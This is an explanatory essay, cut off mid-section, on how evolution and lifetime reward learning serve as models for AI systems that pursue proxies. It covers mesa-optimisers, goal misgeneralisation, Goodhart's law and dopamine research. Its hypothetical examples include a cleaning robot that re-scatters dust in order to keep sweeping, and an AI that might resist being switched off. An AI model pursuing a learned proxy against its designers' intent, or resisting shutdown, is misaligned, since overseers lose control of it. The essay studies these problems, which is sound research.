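# Human reward-seeking and evolutionary fitness as models of capable minds that pursue proxies

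## Fitness, reward, wants and happiness

AI alignment is the field that works on getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. Its researchers use human beings as a model of a capable mind that pursues proxies. A proxy is something that a mind pursues, or an institution measures, in place of a goal because the two usually go together. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies, yet the people it produced pursue things such as food, sex, status and friendship, mostly without a thought for their genes. People are also often good at getting things that neither make them happy nor match what they value on reflection. Alignment researchers use both mismatches to argue that a trained AI system could be highly capable and still pursue something that merely correlated with what its makers wanted. The argument needs finer distinctions than the phrase "what people want" allows,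 and an everyday example can illustrate them.

A student picks up her phone at eleven at night to answer a friend's message. Forty minutes later she is watching short videos that the app has picked for her. She is good at finding clips that hold her attention. She can tell within about a second whether one will, and she knows which app to try when another gets dull. She would say she enjoyed perhaps three of the clips, and she goes to sleep annoyed with herself.

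The student is invented, but her evening is plausible. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, captured the screens of 17 Android users every five seconds for a week and had a language model sort 34,313 screenshots by activity. People who opened a social media app to message someone drifted into other activity over 60% of the time, though the drifting added only slightly to regret. Participants most regretted viewing algorithmically recommended content and comments. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, had 21 people, mostly undergraduates, rate 1,445 sessions soon after each one ended. On seven-point scales, mean regret was 3.46 and mean meaningfulness was 3.15. The gap between the time people meant to spend and the time they felt they had spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as the session's length did (coefficients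 of 0.76 and 0.36). When one model included both, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18.

These samples are small, and 3.46 is moderate regret. The median session in the second study lasted 1.4 minutes, so a forty-minute session is very unusual. Participants also rated the gap and the regret in the same survey, and an annoyed person may well overstate both. Still, people mostly regret departing from their own plan, and the amount they scroll matters much less.

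### Five things in one evening

Inclusive fitness is an organism's effect on how many copies of its genes reach later generations, through its own offspring and those of relatives. The student's session either has no effect on her inclusive fitness or lowers it slightly through lost sleep, and she doesn't think about it in either case.

The innate reward signal is a brain response, set up largely by genes, that strengthens whatever behaviour came before it. Something in the feed, such as a new face, a joke or a hint of approval, presumably triggers it now and then, making the flick of the thumb that came just before a bit more likely next time. This is an inference, because neither study measured brain activity.

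Wanting is the motivational pull toward something, which an observer can measure by effort and approach, such as how often someone reaches for their phone. Liking is the pleasure they feel on getting it. Ahmed and colleagues did not measure enjoyment, so their data cannot separate the two. Ihssen and Wadsley (2021), in *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites*, tried to separate them using a theory of addiction in which repeated drug use makes the brain's wanting system over-reactive without a matching rise in liking. They found that wanting predicted how often people checked the sites and how problematic their use was, but liking did not. In *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, Wadsley and Ihssen (2022) again found that checking and problematic use were associated with felt urges. However, an automatic tendency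 to approach social media cues was common among users generally and was not associated with more problematic use, so different measures of wanting can disagree. These findings are correlational, and both papers treat social media "addiction" as a controversial idea. Dopamine experiments on animals and people separate wanting from liking much more clearly.

Endorsed values are what a person would stand by on reflection, rather than what they want or enjoy at the moment. The student's annoyance at midnight is imperfect evidence of her endorsed values. Regret involves comparing what happened with an imagined better alternative, and someone can feel it because her friends disapprove of phones or because she is tired.

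The five can occur in almost any combination. A parent who gets up at three in the morning for a crying baby acts in line with fitness and with endorsed values, but likes very little about it. A couple who use contraception on a happy weekend away like and want the sex, and probably endorse it, but it doesn't increase their fitness. The word "happiness" can refer to more than one of the five, since people use it both for how a moment feels and for the judgement that a life is going well.

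### Training and what it leaves behind

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does. The system has a policy, a rule that takes in what the system observes and outputs an action. In current systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. After the system acts, a grader, which may be a person or a program, judges the result, and this judgement produces a number called the training reward. An update then changes the adjustable numbers to make actions that preceded a high reward more probable. The cycle repeats, often millions of times.

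Nothing in this loop builds in a desire for reward. The reward determines how the update changes the policy, and training ends with whatever policy happened to score well. (Alex Turner later built an argument about AI on this point.) The loop also has no direct access to the developers' intent, meaning what they want the system to do. The training reward captures that intent only as well as they managed to write it down.

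Problems start when the system meets situations unlike those it was trained in. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example. A system learns to run mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training happens to be red, so a policy that heads for doors earns the same reward as one that heads for red things, and training doesn't favor either one. If the developers then put the system in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go to the doors, or it may navigate competently to the red objects instead.

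More varied training would help with the doors, but a second example from Hubinger and colleagues is harder to fix that way. Pressing a button is the only way to turn on a lamp, which always lights ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay makes it possible to tell from the training environment that the lamp matters rather than the button. But a system that cares about button presses and one that cares about lamplight both press the button as often as they can, so training based only on behaviour cannot distinguish them.

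Both examples separate capability from aim. The system in the maze has learned to navigate, and it can use that skill equally well to reach doors or red objects. Researchers now use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where a system keeps its skill in new conditions but uses it for something other than the goal that training rewarded. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives a human example, in which evolution supplied the writer's hunger and he worked out for himself how to open the fridge and get the Swiss cheese. A person can use the same intelligence to plan a hunger strike.

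The separation has limits, because a mind gets good at things by pursuing them. Its aims therefore affect which skills it develops, as with the student's expertise in short videos. The separation establishes only that competence at hitting a target doesn't guarantee that the target is the right one. How often training produces the wrong target is an empirical question.

### Two mappings

Writers on alignment compare people with AI systems in two different ways, and they don't always notice which one they are using.

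| | Evolution as training | A lifetime as training |
|---|---|---|
| Training process | Natural selection over many generations | Learning in one brain over one life |
| Training reward | Inclusive fitness | The innate reward signal |
| Trained system | The human being | The same person, after years of learning |
| What the system comes to pursue | Food, sex, status, friendship and so on | Learned human values |
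| Gap from designer's goal to reward | None: fitness is not a stand-in for some further goal | From fitness to the innate reward signal |
| Gap from reward to learned aims | From fitness to human aims | From the innate reward signal to learned values |

The single gap in the left-hand column combines the two gaps in the right-hand column. In the student's case, the feed can trigger a reward signal that once tracked useful things, such as news of one's group, without benefiting her genes. This is a gap between fitness and the signal. She then disowns the habit that the signal has strengthened, which is a gap between the signal and her values. An argument such as "people use contraception, so training fails to instil its goal" treats the two gaps as one. They are different problems for an AI developer, because the first calls for a better reward, while the second can persist even with a perfect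 reward.

Each mapping is imperfect. In the left-hand column, natural selection acts on genes, and a brain then learns for decades with no further correction from selection, whereas in a training run updates change the policy directly. The right-hand column resembles machine training more closely, since the reward signal adjusts the learner as it goes. But there selection takes the place of the developers, and it has no intentions. It cannot change the reward when a ten-year-old is learning the wrong lesson, whereas developers can inspect a half-trained system and revise both its reward and its training data.

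The phrase "learned human values" in the right-hand column is also ambiguous. The gap looks small if the phrase means what the student habitually reaches for, since that is roughly what the signal strengthened, but it is wide if the phrase means what she endorses. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue mainly from the left-hand column and Turner argues from the right, so a good part of their disagreement is about which comparison to make.

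### From adaptation-executers to mesa-optimisers

The left-hand mapping began as an argument within biology. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) objected to colleagues who explained present behaviour as an attempt to maximise fitness in present circumstances. They argued that past selection built an organism's current mechanisms, which produce adaptive behaviour today only to the extent that present conditions resemble past ones in the relevant ways. They traced the error to a habit of reading purposes into causal processes: because evolution tends to increase fitness, people assume that organisms strive for it.

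Two years later Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, gave the point its lasting wording, describing organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". In their example, a woman called Susan salts her eggs. Someone who thinks people strive for fitness would ask how the salt raises Susan's fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what salt-preference mechanism she has, if any, and how it fitted the body's need for salt and the chances of finding some in the Pleistocene. If such mechanisms contain goals at all, they are goals like "stay warm" or "protect your infant". Tooby and Cosmides also held that a goal like "maximize your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computational system, though they noted that some colleagues disagreed. If they were right, humans are indifferent to fitness partly because it is unusually hard to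 build in as a goal, and their indifference is weaker evidence about training towards goals that a system could represent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, brought the phrase to new readers. In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky (2007) uses the taste bud as an example. Taste buds drew ancestral humans to sugar and fat when both were scarce, and they still do so now that ice cream offers more sugar, fat and salt than anything those ancestors could have met. Someone deliberately pursuing inclusive fitness would not eat a cookie unless starving. He compares the taste bud with a screwdriver, whose purpose exists in its designer's mind, not in the metal. The essay discusses people and tools rather than AI, but Yudkowsky returned to the theme through 2008 in essays such as *Three Fallacies of Teleology*, and readers concerned with AI picked it up. By the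 following decade they were discussing "optimization daemons", a term that grew out of talk about humans and evolution.

Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace that term, which they thought misleadingly human in flavour. They define an optimiser by what happens inside it: a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle and optimises nothing. The learning algorithm that adjusts a network is an optimiser, which they call the base optimiser, and the score it works to raise is the base objective. If the network that comes out of training also runs a search of its own, it is a mesa-optimiser (from a Greek word offered as the opposite of "meta"), with a mesa-objective that no programmer specified. In symbols, with θ for the network's adjustable numbers and π for its policy:

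θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Training picks the parameters θ whose policy has the highest expected score on the base objective. If the network plans perfectly, its policy is the one that does best on its mesa-objective, O_mesa. The criterion for choosing θ does not include O_mesa, so training affects O_mesa only through the behaviour it leads to.

The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, while the outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the programmers' intended goal and the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate an inner failure with a cleaning robot that has come to value sweeping dusty floors. It cleans well in training, but if it later finds a way to scatter the dust again, it will do so to have more to sweep. These definitions do not cover everything people ordinarily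 worry about, since a network could pursue a wrong target without running any explicit search. Hubinger and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent aims.

Their paper uses evolution as its worked example, with selection as the base optimiser and the human brain as the mesa-optimiser. In a footnote, they say they do not expect the comparison to survive close scrutiny and offer it as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. That is about the right weight to give it, because one case can show that a process which selects on results can produce a planner with other aims, but not how often it does.

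They also name a difference between evolution and machine learning. The genome can carry only limited information about how to build a brain. Early humans could sense food and pain directly, but nothing they saw or heard would have let them infer that DNA exists, so caring about gene copies would have required an inborn model of genetics. Even with such a model, a child who cared only about her genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers her chance of reproducing twenty years later, which takes far more computation than simply feeling pain.

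## Theory and simulation of why selection builds minds that pursue proxies

The effect of almost anything people do on their reproduction is as hard to trace as the effect of a stubbed toe. Suppose a woman in a foraging band has four children over forty adult years, and her innate reward signal fires only when she gives birth. She then gets four signals in about 14,600 days. Each would have to strengthen the few choices that helped among the thousands that made no difference, and nothing about a birth indicates whether the spring berries or the camp by the river contributed to it. Much of her inclusive fitness also depends on whether her children and her relatives' children go on to reproduce, which she may not live to see.

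Animals can't sense their own fitness. A program that learns a video game receives the score through a dedicated channel, but they have no such channel. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call this the "reward paradox". The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace are sensations like any other, so the brain has to infer their value.

The economists Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why people care about food for its own sake and not just as a means to offspring. They argue that genes and individuals hold different information. Over a very long period, ancestors who sought food left more descendants, so genes can carry the information that food is good, but only the individual can know that there is a fig tree behind the next hill. A person who gets hungry and knows about the tree uses both kinds of information. If she had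 a fixed list of inborn actions instead, she could not use what she knows about the tree, and if she cared only about offspring, she would have to discover for herself that eating helps her have them.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this reasoning into a problem that a computer can attack. They start with an agent, meaning a learning program with fixed abilities, and vary only its reward function, the rule that assigns a number to each situation it meets. The agent learns from those numbers throughout a simulated life. A separate fitness function then scores the whole life, and the agent never receives that score. The optimal reward function is the one whose learners end up with the highest fitness on average:

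r\* = argmax_{r ∈ R} E_{M∼P} E_{h∼⟨A(r), M⟩} [F(h)]

Here A(r) is the agent learning from reward function r, and R is the set of candidate reward functions. M is an environment drawn from a distribution P, h is the history of one life in that environment, and F(h) is the fitness of that life.

The formula contains one search inside another. The outer search, over reward functions, finds regularities that hold across all the environments, such as the fact that food satisfies hunger, while the inner search, learning within a lifetime, finds local facts such as where the food is. Alignment writers use two mappings, one in which the training process is selection, which corresponds to the outer search, and one in which it is lifetime learning, which corresponds to the inner search.

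If R includes a reward equal to each increment of fitness, the optimal reward does at least as well as that one by definition. The experiments had to establish whether it does much better and what the better rewards look like.

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every time step on which it is not hungry, and it cannot eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. The best gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so thirst carried a penalty of 0.04 when the agent was hungry. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, because some reward functions made freedom from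 thirst so rewarding that their agents kept drinking and didn't eat often enough.

A second experiment produced something like play. The grid held two boxes, which stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. After that, a closed box always contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. The best reward function made opening a box slightly less bad than ordinary hunger (−0.01 against −0.05). Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they had already learned to reach and open the boxes when the food appeared. Agents with a fitness-based reward only began to learn at that point.

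The largest difference came a year later, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* by Singh, Lewis and colleagues. They simulated a bird in a small maze of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the others. The bird can see the worm only when standing on it. It learns a model of the maze from experience and uses it to plan, but the model does not track where the bird has recently looked. Singh and colleagues considered rewards that combine eating with novelty, meaning an action the bird has not taken lately from its current position.

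| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness itself | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

Rewarding the bird for fitness alone was much worse than giving it no reward. The bird's faulty model predicted food where it had found food before, so the bird got stuck. The best reward was mostly for novelty, with just enough weight on eating to make the bird eat the worm when it reached it.

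The novelty reward also differs from reward shaping, a common engineering technique in which a designer adds hints that speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. The effect of these hints fades as learning continues. Singh and colleagues point out that they could not have solved the bird's problem, because even the best plan its faulty model allows leaves it stuck. The bird needed a different aim that lasted its whole life.

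### Why the advantage depends on limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested how the agent's limits affect which rewards help it. They let the bird see the worm from anywhere and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. From the worst position, it needs to look eight steps ahead to find a route that ends in a meal. With no planning, the bird moves at random, whatever its reward. With eight or more steps, a reward only for eating already produces the best possible behaviour. The novelty reward helped between these extremes, and at some depths it improved behaviour as much as at least two extra steps of planning would.

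They then hid the worm again and compared the novelty-rewarded bird with one that could remember which corridors it had checked. The novelty-rewarded bird ate 0.0745 worms per step and the other ate 0.1153, so novelty was a decent but incomplete substitute for memory. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from its designer's goal. In the 2010 paper, Singh and colleagues quote a similar conclusion from economics, that an agent would do better by caring only about its number of descendants if it fully understood the causal and statistical structure of the world.

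These results explain why selection on limited learners would favour proxies, but it doesn't follow that a sufficiently capable learner would discard them. The agent in these models has the same reward function for life, and greater ability makes it better at pursuing that reward, not at noticing what the reward was for. Whether a learner that outgrows its limits keeps the proxy is a separate question, and in the simulations it does so because the programmers built it that way.

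The results also call for caution because Singh and colleagues chose the ingredients of the rewards by hand, and included novelty because they expected exploration to help. The figure of 408.7 worms shows that a reward can beat fitness by a wide margin, but not how large the margin is for real animals. Singh and colleagues also searched more or less exhaustively for the best reward in their set. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) cites the economist Herbert Simon's remark that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice", or get by, and do not in general optimise. If so, the innate reward signal may be only good enough for the conditions that produced it, which leaves more room for it to go wrong.

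### Rewards that evolve without a fitness score

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman had already let rewards evolve in a simulated world of plants, trees, walls and carnivores. Creatures reproduce if they gather enough energy and die if they starve or meet a carnivore. The simulation does not calculate their fitness.

Each creature has two neural networks. The evaluation network rates how good the creature's situation is, based on what it senses. Genes fully determine this network, and it never changes during the creature's life. The action network chooses what the creature does. It also starts with inherited settings, but learning adjusts them so that actions followed by a rise in the evaluation become more likely. A mutant whose evaluation network rates carnivores highly will therefore learn to approach them and probably leave no offspring.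 Ackley and Littman found that populations that could both evolve and learn survived longer than populations that could do only one.

Ackley and Littman followed one successful population far beyond the planned end of the simulation. At first, the genes that determined how creatures evaluated plants hardly varied, a sign that selection was removing creatures with mutations there. Over many generations, the creatures came to approach plants from birth, without learning to do so. Mutations then began to accumulate in the evaluation genes, because a creature that already headed for food could survive with a poor sense of what was good. Ackley and Littman called this effect "shielding".

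Shielding illustrates that any process that selects by results corrects an aim only where the aim affects behaviour. An aim that makes no difference under present conditions can therefore drift a long way before conditions change and it starts to matter. The same limit applies to training a mesa-optimiser. However, one simulated population can't establish how common such drift is.

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) describes a similar simulation, designed to find out which environments give rise to which rewards. Each agent inherits a parent's reward function with some mutation, uses it for reinforcement learning, and dies of age or hunger.

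### Happiness as a measuring device

The rewards in these simulations keep the same scale for life, but human happiness doesn't seem to. Luis Rayo and Gary Becker offered an explanation in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), which treats happiness as a way to rank options. Their model compares natural selection to an employer who cannot supervise a worker directly and can only design the bonus scheme. Happiness is the bonus, and two limits constrain its design: happiness has a maximum and a minimum, and a person cannot tell two options apart if the difference in happiness between them is too small.

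An example with invented numbers shows why those limits matter. Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 100 and people notice differences of one point or more. If the scale evenly covers daily harvests from 0 to 10,000 calories, one point corresponds to 100 calories, and a forager cannot feel that a patch yielding 2,050 calories is better than one yielding 2,000. If the scale covers only 1,900 to 2,100 calories, one point corresponds to 2 calories and she easily feels the difference, but every harvest above 2,100 feels the same. The simplest version of Rayo and Becker's model takes this narrowing to the extreme, with happiness jumping from its minimum to its maximum at a single benchmark close to what the person can realistically achieve.

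The narrow range has to move when circumstances change. After a run of good harvests, the old benchmark no longer separates good choices from bad ones, so it rises, and a harvest that once felt excellent now feels ordinary (habituation). Neighbours' harvests also indicate what is achievable this season, so the best benchmark takes them into account, and a person who does as well as last year feels worse if everyone around her does better. The calculation that predicts these two effects also predicts that happiness keeps returning to its long-run average.

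On this account, people who pursue lasting happiness are trying to keep their happiness at its peak, but its baseline resets so that it can keep rising and falling. This also suggests how someone could be excellent at getting what she wants and remain no happier for it, without any malfunction.

Habituation does not confirm the model, though, because other mechanisms also predict it. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that people choose goals by expected prediction error, which is roughly U = V − V̂, where V is the real value of pursuing a goal and V̂ is the person's estimate of it. Once the person has learned exactly how good a goal is, U falls to zero and the goal stops attracting them. This explanation does not depend on limits to the range of happiness. Gershman also asks what prevents a mind that sets its own goals from making every situation blissful. Part of his answer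 is that such a mind would not survive long, because it would enjoy even dangerous things like falling off cliffs.

### When greater skill lowers fitness

The optimal reward is optimal over P, the range of environments in which selection took place. An invented example shows what can happen outside that range. A forager's reward is sweetness, and ripe fruit has a sweetness of 6 and adds 6 units of fitness. As long as fruit is the sweetest thing available, she becomes fitter as she gets better at finding sweet food. She averages 5.4 units of fitness a day if she finds fruit on 90% of days, and 0.6 if she finds it on 10%.

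Now someone invents a drink with a sweetness of 10 and a fitness of −1. Let fruit be easy to get, and suppose that the forager takes the drink whenever she finds it and eats fruit otherwise. If she finds the drink a fraction p of the time, then

average sweetness = 6 + 4p

average fitness = 6(1 − p) − p = 6 − 7p

An unskilled searcher who finds the drink 10% of the time averages a sweetness of 6.4 and a fitness of 5.3. An expert who finds it 90% of the time gets more of the sweetness she pursues, averaging 9.6, but her average fitness falls to −0.3. Average fitness is negative whenever p, the chance of finding the drink, exceeds 6/7, or about 86%.

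She judges sweetness correctly, but is harmed because the drink ranks first on the proxy and has a lower fitness value than the fruit it displaces. If the drink had a fitness value of 7, the same expertise would have helped her. Whether skill at pursuing a proxy helps or harms therefore depends on what ranks highest on the proxy, and new technology tends to add things at the top. Contraception has a similar effect because it separates sex from offspring. In the video game CoinRun, researchers put a trained system in a similar position by moving a coin that had always been at the end of the level.

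### Goodhart's law and its exceptions

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers rely on them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, Yohan John, Leigh Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue that a single mechanism, which they call proxy failure, operates in brains, markets, institutions and ecosystems. In colonial Hanoi, officials paid for each rat's tail that people handed in, so people cut off the tails and let the rats go on breeding. Teachers rewarded for test scores teach to the test, and a firm that pays staff by a performance metric encourages them to raise it in whatever way is easiest. A peahen that chooses a mate by his tail favours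 males that put their resources into tails. In the brain, dopamine signals stand in for the worth of an action, and addictive drugs can trigger those signals even when the action isn't worthwhile.

These cases all involve a regulator with a goal, a proxy that it uses to reward or select, and agents that can affect the proxy. The agents don't need to intend anything, and peacocks presumably don't. John and colleagues claim that whenever the proxy is imperfect, it comes under pressure that tends to make it a worse guide to the goal, though they add that the failure is often only partial. A regulator may also revise the proxy, but the agents then adapt again, and this cycle can continue indefinitely.

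A pressure is not yet a loss, and in one standard case selecting on an imperfect proxy helps however hard one selects. Let P be the proxy, V the value of an option and E the error, with P = V + E. Suppose that V follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ_V², and that E is independent of V and normal with mean zero and variance σ_E². Then the expected value of an option that scores p is

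E[V | P = p] = μ + [σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_E²)] (p − μ)

The fraction in brackets lies between 0 and 1, so a higher score always predicts a higher value, but the expected value rises by less than the score does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If value and error each have mean zero and variance 1, the fraction is one half. A buyer who picks the highest-scoring of 100 options can then expect a score of about 3.5 and a value of about 1.8. If she picks the best of 10,000, she can expect a score of about 5.4 and a value of about 2.7. Her expected disappointment, the gap between score and value, grows from about 1.8 to 2.7, but the value she can expect grows by the same amount. If she had known V exactly, she could have expected values of about 2.5 and 3.9.

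This case assumes a fixed set of options that don't respond to the selection. The mechanism that John and colleagues describe starts when the options do respond, as when someone in Hanoi realises that a rat can survive without its tail. The formula also requires the error to be unrelated to the value, and the fruit and the drink violate this. The gap between sweetness and fitness is 0 for the fruit and 11 for the drink, so the error is greatest where the value is lowest.

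The effect of selection also depends on how the error is distributed. Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution but more common in a heavy-tailed one, where the highest scores come mostly from luck. Imagine a university that admits applicants by test score, using a scanner that occasionally adds points, usually a few but sometimes several thousand. Admitting the top tenth works well. Admitting only the top one in a million selects people whose forms the scanner misread, and their ability is that of the average applicant. If V is normal and E is independent of it and has heavy enough tails (a Student's t distribution, for instance), then as the cut-off t rises, E[V | P ≥ t] first increases and then falls back to μ.

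Even so, the result falls only to the average, not below it. A proxy leaves matters worse than no selection would only if its error is related to value, as with the drink, or if pursuing it uses up something else that matters.

### Goods that the proxy leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analyzed the case where goods compete for resources. They describe the state of the world by n features, each with a lowest possible level. True utility depends on all of these features, but the proxy depends on only some. Raising any feature takes resources, which are limited. Under these assumptions, a process that converges on the highest proxy score the resources allow drives every feature left out of the proxy to its lowest level, because lowering an omitted feature frees resources that could raise the proxy further.

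Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y. The budget requires that 2^x + 2^y be at most 20, and neither feature can go below zero. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Starting from x = 3 and y = 3, optimisation could proceed like this:

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
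| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy and true utility rise together while some of the budget is unused. After that, each gain in happiness reduces beauty, and the loss per unit of happiness grows. The last step raises happiness by only 0.08 and lowers beauty by a whole unit. Someone monitoring only the proxy would see steady improvement from start to finish.

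Whether driving the omitted features to their minimum does harm depends on the starting point. From x = 2 and y = 2, true utility rises from 4 to the same 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried to guarantee harm by adding a condition called compactness, which requires that, for any level of true utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Neth objects that this guarantees a loss only if the minimum of some omitted feature is low enough, which it may not be. The condition also excludes every utility function with a lower bound, although a proxy can clearly do damage under such a function.

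Neth replaces it with two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome. The more demanding condition, Actual Balance, holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, because the best feasible state has about 3.32 of each feature and a true utility of 6.64. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2).

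Neth considers Actual Balance plausible because the world is already at least somewhat well-rounded. That seems right for a functioning hospital or a healthy person, but less so for someone starving, whose life would improve if she thought only about food for a week. The results also cover only where optimisation ends up, so without further assumptions about the path, we cannot tell from them how soon the decline begins or whether anyone optimises far enough to reach it.

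The theorem overstates the danger for people in one respect, because it assumes that more of each measured feature always raises the proxy, whereas many innate rewards fade once a need is met. Juechems and Summerfield argue that animals try to reduce the distance between their present state and several set points at once, so water is rewarding to a thirsty animal but nearly worthless to one that has drunk enough. A mind with many such rewards has little reason to sacrifice everything else to one of them. Juechems and Summerfield think that people also acquire set points for learned goals such as financial stability or moral worth. Some people never seem to have enough money or status, though, and the theorem fits their pursuit of these better than it fits thirst.

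Neth also reviews remedies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a proxy which keeps changing to track the features that currently matter most and least can lead to the best outcome, provided that everything else stays constant. Neth replies that this requires measuring the things that people used a proxy for because they were hard to measure. He suggests the less ambitious policy of optimising the proxy until things are noticeably getting worse, then stopping and looking for a better one. This requires only a rough sense of whether things are getting better or worse, though with an AI system it also assumes that the system will let people switch it off. Selection cannot follow this policy within a lifetime. A person's benchmark for a satisfying drink may adjust in weeks, as Rayo and Becker's model would predict, but that changes only how much sweetness it takes to please her. Replacing sweetness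 with a better proxy would take many generations.

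## Brain experiments that separate wanting from liking

Genes can make sweetness rewarding, but each animal still has to learn what leads to it. The standard account of that learning uses the reward prediction error, the gap between how well things turn out and how well the animal predicted they would. Engineers use the same quantity in temporal difference learning, a method of training machines by adjusting their predictions from one moment to the next. In symbols, the error at time t is

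δ(t) = r(t) + γV̂(t+1) − V̂(t)

Here r(t) is the reward received, and V̂(t) and V̂(t+1) are the predicted values of the present and next states. The value of a state is the total reward the animal can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less because of the discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1. After each step, the learner adds a fraction α of the error to V̂(t), so its predictions stop changing once the errors are zero.

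Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, argued that neurons releasing the chemical messenger dopamine transmit this error to much of the brain. They cited electrode recordings of single neurons in awake monkeys. A monkey received a drop of fruit juice if it touched a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, their firing fell below its resting rate when the juice would have arrived, more than a second after the light. Nothing happened in the room at that moment, so the dip must reflect an internal record of when the juice was due.

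A simplified version of the task, with invented numbers, reproduces all three results. Let the juice give a reward of 10, γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so let the state before it have a value of 0.

| Trial | Predicted value of the light | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 6.75 | 2.5 |
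| After long training | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| After long training, juice withheld | 10 | 9 | −10 |

On the first trial the juice is a complete surprise, so the error is 10, and half of it is added to the light's value. On the second, the light produces an error of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 and the juice an error of 10 − 5 = 5. The error keeps moving to the light until the juice produces none. The full model of Schultz and colleagues divides the delay into many short steps, so it can also predict the timing of the dip. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, a review of such recordings, describes the expected effect when juice comes late, with a dip at the original time and a burst at the new one.

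After training, the light triggers the burst that juice once did, although light has no food value. An animal can thus learn to pursue things that only predict what its genes made rewarding. The neurons also responded much the same way to apple and to juice, so the burst seems to indicate how much better than expected an event was, but little about what the event was.

These recordings are correlational, but *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction* reports that stimulating dopamine neurons at the time of reward can be enough to start and sustain reward-seeking. Dopamine therefore looks like part of the innate reward signal, but not much like pleasure. The trained monkey's juice presumably tastes as good as it did on the first day, yet the dopamine neurons no longer respond to it.

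### A dispute about what dopamine teaches

*Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* cites about two dozen studies in support of the view that dopamine signals reward prediction errors. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, suspected that researchers had tested this view only in situations where a rival theory makes the same predictions. An animal that learns from prediction errors tracks how often reward follows a cue. Under the rival theory, an animal that receives something meaningful looks back to work out which cues preceded it more often than expected by chance, and dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. Jeong and colleagues call their model ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency for causal relations").

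They ran eleven tests on mice in which the two theories predict different results. In the simplest, mice that had never done a laboratory task received drops of sugar solution at random, every 12 seconds on average. If dopamine signals prediction error, the response should be largest for the first drops and shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the response grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so slowly learning that sugar is good cannot explain the growth.

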